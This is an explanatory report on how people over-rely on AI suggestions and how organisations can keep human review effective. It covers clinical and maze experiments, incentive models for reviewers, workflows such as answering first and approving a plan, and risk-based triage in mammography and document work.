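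Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance on the AI in a study of 114 people working on hard mazes. Each participant earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other.

Errors are unusually easy to spot in a maze, because a wrong route has to cross a wall and anyone who follows the line will see it. A wrong assumption in a financial report has no such visible sign. One in five suggestions in the studies also contained an error, which is frequent enough to keep people alert. The studies show that over-reliance responds to effort and reward, but not that any realistic reward would make people check work that is almost always right.

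### Doctors and language models

An older study, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence professionals. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

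Those suggestions were simple categories. A language model also gives an argument for its answer, which could help a doctor find a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors.

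About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training and the freedom to ignore the AI weren't enough to protect them. Although GPT-4o is now an old model, the result depends little on how good it was, because the researchers chose the errors. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that the error-free group received. The comparison also can't show how either group would have done without AI.

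A smaller study more closely resembles everyday review of drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. Most therefore let serious mistakes through, even though their job was to correct the drafts. The study was a simulation without a comparison group, so it can't show whether the doctors would have written better replies themselves.

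People over-rely on AI even when errors are common. In the experiments with imperfect AI on recruiting, mazes, mammograms and patient messages, 15% to 30% of the AI's outputs were wrong. It is harder to study how people behave when only one output in 300 is wrong, because an experimenter would need thousands of reviews to observe a handful of misses. Research on visual search suggests that people would miss a larger share of the errors when errors are that rare.

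### What it would cost to pay for attention

An employer might pay people to get things right, as the maze study did, but this rewards checking less when the AI is rarely wrong. If the AI gets one maze in five wrong, a 50-cent prize makes a perfect check worth ten cents on average, compared with half a cent if it gets one in a hundred wrong.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI becomes more reliable, keeping a human supervisor vigilant gets more expensive. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the argument formally and extend it. It rests on five premises:

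1. The AI sometimes makes mistakes, and a person who makes an effort can catch them.
2. Effort costs the person something, and the employer can't observe it.
3. The employer can find out whether finished work is correct, at least for a sample, and bases pay on that.
4. Pay can't be negative, so the employer can't fine people for mistakes.
5. The person knows how often the AI errs and does whatever leaves her best off.

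Suppose a check costs the reviewer $10 worth of effort and finds every error. If she doesn't check, she still earns her bonus whenever the AI happens to be right. Checking raises her chance of earning it only by the AI's error rate, so she will check only if

error rate × bonus ≥ $10.

The bonus per correct report has to be at least $50 when the AI gets 20% of reports wrong, $1,000 when it gets 1% wrong, and $10,000 when it gets 0.1% wrong. Since she now gets every report right, the employer pays the bonus on every report.

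A more complex bonus, such as a large sum for a long run of correct reports, may slow the growth in pay but can't stop it. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. For a person who is indifferent to risk, their lower bound on pay rises with the logarithm of one over the error rate. Going from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises that bound by half, while the simple bonus rises tenfold.

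*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) applies the same logic to investment projects that people and AI carry out together. In the model, better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the extra pay needed to keep her from shirking.

The fourth and fifth premises are the easiest to question. If the employer could charge the reviewer $1,000 for each escaped error, the threat alone would make her check even at a 1% error rate, and she would never have to pay. Few employees would accept such terms, but the risk of losing a good job has a similar effect if managers can trace errors to the person who approved them. Doctors and engineers may also check because they don't want to hurt anyone. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the research for managers, asserts that professional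 norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The claim is plausible, but the model leaves out such motives and so doesn't establish it.

Motivating a reviewer to check becomes unaffordable when her pay depends on accuracy, because a good AI produces accurate reports whether or not she checks them. Paying her to catch planted errors removes this problem. Suppose the employer secretly plants an error in 5% of drafts and pays $200 each time the reviewer catches one. Checking then earns her an average of $10 per report, however good the AI is. Yin and colleagues show that such a scheme sustains effort at a limited cost, though it works only if reviewers can't tell drafts with planted errors from ordinary ones.

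### When a better AI does need less supervision

One reply to the paradox is that perhaps nobody should be checking an AI that is hardly ever wrong. Collins makes a version of this argument about the recruiters. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time, so he would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Even recruiters whose AI was always right followed its advice only about 85% of the time.

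A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics. The magazine also reports that in about 75% of studies of how people respond to advice from algorithms, people distrusted and overrode the advice even after hearing that it was more accurate. More careful review makes little sense when the reviewer's corrections are wrong as often as they are right. But an average over many cases can hide the value of a reviewer who makes several minor decisions worse and prevents one disaster, so these findings are most relevant where all errors are about equally serious.

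If a reviewer can catch errors, a check that takes $10 of effort is worthwhile when the error rate times the loss from a missed error is more than $10. If the employer has to use the simple bonus, that product must exceed the bonus itself, which is more than $10.

| Loss from one escaped error | Bonus is worth paying if the AI's error rate is above | Check is worth the effort if the AI's error rate is above |
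|---|---|---|
| $500 | 14% | 2% |
| $5,000 | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| $50,000 | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| $500,000 | 0.45% | 0.002% |

Suppose an error in a report costs $5,000. If the AI gets more than 4.5% of reports wrong, the employer pays a bonus that gets the reviewer to check. If it gets fewer than 0.2% wrong, checking wastes time. Between those rates, $10 of effort would prevent a larger expected loss, but the bonus needed to get that effort would exceed what the employer saves. Just below 4.5%, each unchecked report loses about $220 on average.

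An improving AI has to pass through this range. When the employer stops paying the bonus, the share of bad reports that reach clients jumps from zero to almost 4.5%, then falls as the AI gets better. Dell'Acqua's own model follows the same pattern. People make perfect decisions when the AI is useless, because they do all the work, and when it is perfect. They do worse in between, where the AI is good enough to rely on but still makes mistakes.

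According to Wharton, a rational firm might delay adopting the better AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option is hard to justify if the firm can reward checking directly, because it would give up accuracy on every task to improve attention on a few.

Firms also need to know that they have reached the safe end of the range. With a threshold of 0.2%, that would take about 1,500 clean audits in a row. A firm that stops checking because it gets few complaints may still be in the middle of the range, especially if most errors take months to surface.

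### Motivation, misjudgement and lack of means

A skimmed report looks the same whatever the reason for skimming it, but the reason determines what will help.

Some reviewers know the risk but find that checking isn't worth the effort. The recruiters are the clearest example, since their instructions stated how accurate the AI was. The reviewer in the contracting argument is another. Giving such people more statistics about the AI or another training course would change little. Checking has to be made easier or rewarded, or the team that approved the work has to bear some of the consequences of the errors it missed. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-rely on AI less when checking takes less effort or when rewards are higher.

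Others would check if they knew how often the AI was wrong. A run of good results, like the ten correct suggestions that opened the mammogram study, gives people a reason to trust a system before they have seen it fail. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, a model of AI advice that can harm third parties, treats overestimating the AI's accuracy separately from the user's choice of effort. The difference matters for pay because people respond to the error rate they believe in. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, a $100 bonus makes a perfect check worth $10, but a reviewer who thinks the rate is 1% will value it at $1. Over-trust can lose far more time downstream than it saves, as Lijo's figures showed. To correct it, managers have to measure error rates separately for each type of task and tell reviewers about the mistakes they let through.

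*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers and 936 real uses of generative AI, in which greater confidence in the AI went with less critical thinking. Confidence alone doesn't show that a worker misjudged the AI. Some may have trusted it too much, while others may have been right to spend their effort elsewhere.

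A third group wants to check but can't. If the reviewer with six hours for checking receives 40 reports a day, she has nine minutes for each, and a check takes 24. More time won't help if she doesn't know enough to recognise the error. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong answers. A bonus would only penalise these reviewers for missing errors they had no way of finding. They need fewer outputs to review, easier access to the evidence, or a colleague who knows the subject.

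Managers can often find out why reviewers miss errors by giving them drafts whose errors the managers already know, then changing one condition at a time to see whether they catch more. Halving the workload for a week tests whether reviewers lack time, and showing them the AI's true error rate tests whether they misjudge how often it is wrong. If neither change helps, but the same reviewers find the errors when a large reward depends on it, the problem is motivation. If they still miss errors with a light workload, accurate figures and a strong incentive, managers need a different reviewer or a better way to expose the errors.

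## Workflows that make people think before they accept

An organisation can rearrange the task so that reviewers have to think before they can accept a draft, instead of asking them to be more careful. For example, they might write down their own answer before opening the AI's, or approve a plan before the AI writes anything.

All of these arrangements take time. The 120-minute report from earlier takes at least 30 minutes with AI, so the speed-up is at most fourfold, and each extra minute lowers that maximum. The extra minutes in this table are invented but plausible for a report of that size.

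| Design | What the person starts with | What the person must do | Extra minutes | Speed-up ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The request and sources, but no draft | Write down the main conclusions, then compare | 15 | 2.7 |
| Forced pause or advice on demand | The request and sources, with the draft delayed or behind a button | Wait, or decide to ask | 2 | 3.8 |
| Plan approval | The AI's plan, or a written specification | Correct and approve it before the AI starts | 8 | 3.2 |
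| Small steps | A quarter of the draft at a time | Read each part in full before the next | 6 | 3.3 |
| Explanation or handwork | The finished draft, or a draft with a gap | Explain the result, or do a set part unaided | 10 | 3.0 |

The extra time is worthwhile only if it prevents later repairs or stops errors from reaching the report's users. The evidence that it does so is much stronger for some of these designs than for others.

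### Cognitive forcing before ChatGPT

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, a term for anything that pushes a person to think analytically when making a decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea with AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

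When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% under the three forcing designs. Forcing also raised how often people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who worked without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Over all the questions, people did about the same with forcing (57% right) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (roughly 67%) than without it (72%). They seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. Forcing therefore makes sense only where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one.

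The three forcing designs didn't differ clearly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay. But the 30-second delay was long for questions that took about 35 seconds each on average.

Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the least favourable ratings, although the average gap in liking was small (3.6 compared with 3.8 out of 5) and could be chance. The benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among low scorers it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance, though both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient.

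Forcing can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing may be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept an AI's answer.

### Forming a view before the AI does

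When people use a language model, their own answer may be an essay or a diagnosis instead of a choice from a list, so answering before they see the model's answer takes longer.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 online participants to act as city councillors. In the scenario, a company had polluted the city's water and offered to deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them unreliable, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They scored points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about how far to trust them, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a GPT-4o chatbot for all, part or none of that time.

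| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People who started alone scored higher than the others when they had 30 minutes, but lower when they had 10. This reversal is statistically clear, but the differences among the 30-minute groups are not, so the benefit of starting alone is only a tendency.

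Among people who had the chatbot from the start, those with 30 minutes made at most 0.3 more arguments of their own than those with 10, compared with about two more among people who started alone. With 30 minutes, consulting the chatbot at the end led to less one-sided essays than having no chatbot, with about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 people who did this had argued only against the offer before using the chatbot, and those eight then added an average of about two arguments for the offer.

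Whether thinking first is worth the time depends on how good the essay has to be. People who had 10 minutes and the chatbot from the start got about two-thirds of the top score in a third of the time. People who had 10 minutes but got the chatbot only at the end, often too late to use it well, did worst. A busy office could put its workers in the same position if it tells them to think first without giving them more time.

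Answering before seeing the AI's analysis added little time, if any, in a study of doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of a case. Those who answered first took 688 seconds per case and those who saw the AI first took 631, a 9% difference that could be due to chance. They scored 82% and 85% respectively, also not a clear difference, and both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored before consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so for these doctors, their own mistakes were a bigger risk than the AI's.

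The order also affected the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An analysis that repeats the doctor's answers is little use as a check, and the simplest remedy is to have the AI answer in a separate session that never includes the person's view.

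People who answer before seeing the AI's answer may cling to their own. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that doctors with GPT-5's help had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% without it. They rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so they could have gained about another 20 percentage points by following it more often. Answering first is easiest to justify when the person knows something the AI doesn't.

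### Approving a plan or a specification

A plan is shorter than the work it leads to, so misunderstandings are quicker to find and easier to fix in the plan. But people may approve a plausible plan as readily as a plausible draft.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025, *Plan-Then-Execute*) had 248 people use an AI assistant, built on the now outdated GPT-3.5, for simulated chores such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Depending on their group, participants could edit the assistant's plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. Taking part helped people fix flawed plans and errors in their execution, but it was mentally demanding and didn't make people better at judging whether to trust the outcome. In some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse. Three of the six plans were already correct, so editing couldn't improve them.

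*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people questions about an AI plan would make them read it more critically. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

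People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who imagined failures, but neither group differed clearly from those who only clicked. However, in an analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, people who looked for assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than people who answered no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, but the results are too inconsistent to establish that it helps. Participants rated the combination of the two exercises as the most helpful, although it had no clear advantage in catching errors.

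Interviews with 12 other people suggest that such questions might help because they often prompt people to go back to source documents they had skipped or barely looked at.

Some programmers use a more demanding version of plan approval, in which they agree on a written specification of what the software must do before an AI writes any of it. Farrag (2026) argues for this in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*. The paradox is that AI tools make individual programmers faster while the systems they build become less dependable, which Farrag attributes more to weak specifications than to weak models.

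Farrag bases the argument on the economics of contracts. A firm can buy standard goods with little paperwork, but it needs a detailed contract when the goods are custom-made, the supplier is unpredictable and the two deal with each other often. AI-written code meets all three conditions, because it has to fit one particular codebase, the same instructions can produce different code, and many programmers ask for it every day. Writing specifications should therefore be worth the time. Farrag considers ordinary review enough for a small, self-contained change where a mistake would only be cosmetic, but says a change that affects several parts of a system needs an approved specification that automated tests can enforce.

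The evidence for better specifications is weaker than the argument for them. Farrag reviews 67 sources with conflicting findings on speed and reliability, but these conflicts aren't evidence that better specifications would resolve them. More direct evidence comes from a pilot with 14 engineers at one company, who worked as usual for two months and then used Spec Kit for two months. Spec Kit is a GitHub tool that turns a written specification into a plan and a list of tasks.

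Writing the specification took 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature. Late emergency fixes fell from 3–5 per sprint (a short planning cycle) to 1–2. The share of changed lines that engineers reverted within two weeks fell from 12–18% to 6–10%, and a typical feature took 6–9 working days instead of 8–12. These figures are approximate. The pilot shows that a team can work this way, but it doesn't establish that specifications caused the improvement, because it had no control group and the AI models may have improved over the four months.

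Specifications fail when nobody thinks about them. Farrag describes early reports that Spec Kit cut the preparation of requirements, designs and test plans from about 12 hours to 15 minutes of human steering. If nobody thinks beyond those 15 minutes, the specification is an AI draft that somebody approved. Tests offer limited protection if the same AI writes them and the code, because it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

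In *Agentic Code Review*, the developer Osmani (2026) describes the most extreme example, the workflow of a programmer called Kun Chen. Chen writes detailed plans, sets 20 to 30 agents to work on them for hours, and produces about 40 pull requests a day while reading hardly any of the code. An automated check examines each change before it joins the shared code. Osmani considers this reasonable for someone who works alone, but warns against copying it in a team whose software has many users.

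### Steps small enough to read

Someone who approved a good plan may still have to review thousands of lines of code. Osmani advises telling agents to make changes small enough for a person to read, because reviewers tend to either reject a huge pull request or approve it without reading it properly. For the report, the writer would read each quarter of the draft before the AI wrote the next, and could correct a wrong assumption in the first quarter before the other three depended on it.

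The six extra minutes in the table cover only the time it takes to stop and start again. A larger drawback is that the AI can't work unattended, so the workflow loses the much higher ceiling that is possible in the model by Demirer and colleagues when a person checks only the end result. Small steps are worth that loss only when a check at the end would miss errors or find them too late to fix easily.

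Osmani's advice is based on experience and industry data, not on a controlled test comparing how people review small and large changes. *AI Watchdog* cites related research on data analysis, in which people were better at checking and steering the AI's work when the task was split into subgoals and assumptions they could edit. This supports breaking work up, but it doesn't separate the effect of smaller pieces from that of being able to edit them.

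Reviewing work in small steps can also hide problems that only show up in the whole. Farrag notes that AI-written code may work in isolation and still break conventions used elsewhere in a large codebase. A reviewer who approves 20 sound pieces may never check whether they fit together. She also has to give 20 approvals instead of one, so she has more chances to stop reading before she approves.

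### Explaining the result or doing part of it by hand

In a 2025 survey by the company Clutch, which Farrag cites, 59% of 800 respondents used AI-written code they didn't fully understand. An explain-back rule addresses this by requiring people to explain work before they submit it. Someone submitting a report, for example, might have to state its main conclusion, the source of its key figure and the assumption most likely to be wrong.

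Osmani recommends a related rule for software. Before anyone reviews a change, the submitter should state its purpose and provide test results and proof that somebody ran the code. Without this, a reviewer may be, as one developer put it, "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The rule adds work for the submitter but may save more for the reviewer, who no longer has to guess the change's purpose.

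Submitters can evade the rule by having the AI write the explanation. Osmani suggests having the agent record what it was trying to do and which options it ruled out. That record can help a reviewer, but it doesn't show that the submitter understands the work. A short conversation is harder to fake, especially if a colleague picks a figure at random and asks how the submitter knows it is right.

Doing a set part of the work by hand gives the person an independent result to compare with the AI's. A report writer could calculate the most important figure from the raw data before looking at the AI's draft, which might also keep her in practice. The benefit is limited to the part she does herself, so the method fails if she always chooses the easiest part.

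Osmani reports no controlled test of the explanation rule. The closest parallel to working by hand in these experiments is the group that had 30 minutes and used the chatbot last. But those people worked on the whole essay without it for 20 minutes, so their results offer little evidence about reserving a ten-minute part of a task to do by hand.

### When the extra minutes come back

Suppose 30 of every 100 AI drafts of the 120-minute report contain a serious error. An ordinary check finds 24 of them and misses six, and the writer redoes those 24 by hand. With 30 minutes spent on every draft and another 120 on each one redone, the average report takes 30 + 0.24 × 120 = 58.8 minutes.

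Now suppose she spends eight minutes correcting the AI's plan first, which prevents 10 of the 30 bad drafts, mostly ones where the AI would have misread the request. Her check finds 16 of the remaining 20. The average falls to 38 + 0.16 × 120 = 57.2 minutes, so correcting the plan saves more time than it takes, and fewer errors reach the client.

Writing down her own conclusions first takes 15 minutes and doesn't prevent any bad drafts. Suppose it helps her notice three of the six errors she would otherwise have missed. The average rises to 45 + 0.27 × 120 = 77.4 minutes, partly because she now finds more drafts to redo.

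The result changes if the AI can fix its own work. The third column shows the case where a second draft is always sound and takes another 30 minutes to request and check.

| Way of working | Average minutes, repairs by hand | Average minutes, repairs by AI | Reports that reach the client with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 58.8 | 37.2 | 6% |
| Plan approved first | 57.2 | 42.8 | 4% |
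| Own conclusions first | 77.4 | 53.1 | 3% |

Approving the plan saves the writer time only when repairs are slow. With quick repairs, it adds 5.6 minutes per report, which is worthwhile if an error that reaches the client wastes more than 280 minutes (5.6/0.02). Writing her own conclusions first never saves her time, because it leads to more repairs. Compared with an ordinary check, it is worthwhile if such an error wastes more than 620 minutes with repairs by hand, or 530 with repairs by AI.

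A better AI weakens the case for approving the plan and for writing conclusions first. If only three drafts in 100 were bad and the other proportions stayed the same, approving the plan would add about seven minutes per report, even with repairs by hand. An error that escaped review would have to waste almost 59 hours to justify approving the plan, and about 85 hours to justify writing conclusions first.

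### When friction becomes a ritual

These calculations assume that people do the extra step properly. Someone who approves 15 plans a day may soon start approving them without reading them. The organisation would then lose some time on every task without catching any more errors.

The experiments can't rule this out, because they were too short for habits to form. Sessions took about 15 minutes in the meal study and about an hour in the study of AI plans. The questions about plans also had no wrong answers, so participants could have picked anything and moved on. Participants who were asked about assumptions looked at more steps than they had to, but they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus.

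People who do only what a procedure requires may still be thinking. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, of the 43 doctors who answered first, 14 typed only the required text into the chat, but all 14 changed their answers after reading the AI's analysis.

A step is also harder to fake if the next stage depends on what the person produces. A careless specification leads to a bad draft, which the writer then has to fix. If she writes down an estimate before seeing the AI's figure, software can compare the two and prompt her to explain any large gap. A 30-second wait produces nothing to use or check, so it is probably the easiest of these designs to complete without thinking.

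People have little reason to think hard about an approval that changes nothing, so the reviewer's decision must also have consequences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory review, where the work can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection or correction changes what can happen next.

Managers can test whether a review step still works by occasionally planting an error in a plan, as they might in a finished draft. If most reviewers approve the flawed plan, the organisation should redesign the step or drop it.

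## Workflows that ration what people must review

A reviewer who thinks hard about every report can still run out of time. With 40 reports a day and six hours to check them, the reviewer can either give 15 a full 24-minute check and approve the other 25 unread, or spend nine minutes on each of the 40.

Suppose four of the 40 reports are bad and a full check finds 95% of bad reports. On Lijo's search curve, a nine-minute check would find about 67%, so giving every report nine minutes catches an average of 2.7 bad reports a day. Fully checking 15 reports chosen at random catches an average of only 1.4. Full checks of 15 reports are better only if those 15 include more than about 71% of the bad ones. The curve probably overstates how much a short check finds, since some errors appear only when a reviewer rebuilds a figure from its source, but the calculation shows how much the result depends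 on choosing the right reports to check.

### Sorting by risk

To sort by risk, an organisation scores each item before anyone reads it and has people spend more time on items that score above a cut-off. The score may come from a simple fact, such as whether a software change touches the payment system, or from an AI. Scoring takes little human time, but a bad item with a low score gets the least attention.

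The best evidence on this design comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could decide which scans need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

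1. An AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of scans at each score.
2. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or below, and two read each scan that scored 10. Only 7.2% of scans scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers had instructions to turn the marks on only after finishing their own reading.
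4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two colleagues. For roughly the riskiest 1%, they had instructions to recall unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

A person therefore read every scan, and the AI determined only how many people read each one. The third step also used one of the thinking-first designs, because readers formed a view before they saw the marks.

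The equivalent of an escaped defect here is an interval cancer, one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancer results, which took two more years to collect.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
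|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Readings fell by 44.2%, from about 2.07 per woman to 1.15. Standard reading averages slightly more than two, apparently because the count includes the meetings about difficult scans. If every scan still needs one reader, readings can't fall by more than about 52%, so MASAI achieved most of the reduction this design allows. Readers found 5.5 cancers per thousand readings instead of 2.4.

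The trial counted readings, not the time they took. Radiologists may spend longer on a scan if they check each of the AI's marks, and less time if they know the scan has a low score. The saving in hours could therefore be larger or smaller than 44%.

Detection improved without many more false alarms, and the radiologists don't seem to have simply accepted the AI's warnings. They recalled only 38.9% of the scans in the highest-risk group, where they were told to lean towards recall.

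The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which helps show whether reading most scans once missed more cancers. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result just meets that test, but it doesn't establish a reduction. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was clearly higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%).

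Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours, which is reassuring, but *Augmentation or erosion* points out that MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

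Sorting alone can't explain the extra cancers detected, because removing a second reader doesn't help the first one see more. The AI also showed readers where to look, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The researchers hoped the scores would bias radiologists toward flagging high-risk scans and away from flagging low-risk ones. This is risky because attention fades when errors are rare, but the interval-cancer result suggests that it did no serious harm in this trial, where most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening scans a year.

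MASAI went from two readers to one for low-risk scans, but most offices have one reader at best, so copying it would take them from one to none. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes some evidence on that step from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several ways of reading the same scans. One radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), and AI alone found about as many (0.98). However, the review advises against using its own pooled estimate because three prospective studies of AI in screening addressed such different questions.

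### When an AI scores its own work

In MASAI, the AI scored scans before a person interpreted them. Office workers more often receive a finished draft, and the obvious source of a risk score is the AI that wrote the draft. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much reading such a score could save.

The study used six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting a fund's terms, screening names against a list and reconciling a balance. Four AI models did each kind of work with three versions of a tool. The plain version just did the task. The second had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each item, and to decline when the document didn't support an answer. The third did the same, then checked its output against the source to correct errors. Each combination ran three times, producing 5,093 scored items.

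Ahuja then calculated how many items a person would have to review to leave no more than 1% of all items wrong. The calculation assumes the person starts with the lowest-confidence items and stops at a cut-off. Ahuja set the cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half, because an office has to choose its cut-off before it sees the next batch of work.

| Version of the tool | Items correct before review | Items to review | Set-ups that stayed within the 1% limit | Response time |
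|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also checks its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and stated confidence saved reading by ranking the items, but they didn't make the answers more accurate. With about five wrong items in every hundred, reviewing a random 49% would leave between two and three errors. The ranking did better than that, though it was weak. Given one right and one wrong item, the second version's stated confidence was higher for the right one only about 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

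Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. The extra time hardly matters if a person needs a minute to review each item, because reviewing five fewer items in a hundred would save five minutes and add only about ten seconds of computing. Reliability is a better reason for caution. With perfect hindsight, a reviewer would have needed to inspect 47% of the self-checking version's items, so a cut-off that sent only 44% for review was probably too lenient. Ahuja calls self-checking the only version that failed to stay within the error limit, but the second version also failed in three set-ups, and a difference of one set-up in 20 could easily be chance.

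The 100% for the plain tool is a result of the method. A tool that doesn't state its confidence gives the reviewer no way to rank its outputs, so the calculation assumes she reviews everything, even in tasks where the tool is never wrong. All the models extracted fund terms perfectly with every version of the tool, so a manager who had audited enough of that work could reasonably stop reading it, even without a confidence signal. Only about 80% of reconciliation items were correct, so managers should keep reading those.

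No human reviewers took part, so the figures assume that a person finds every error in the items she inspects. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. Confidence was least informative when the tools summarised real documents, where it was almost no better than guessing (52%). This kind of sorting lets confident mistakes through, and they may be more common in the open-ended work that takes longest to check.

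### Limits on size and on unfinished work

Unlike sorting, a cap limits the work that arrives for review. It either rejects changes above a certain size or stops people from submitting more while too much is waiting.

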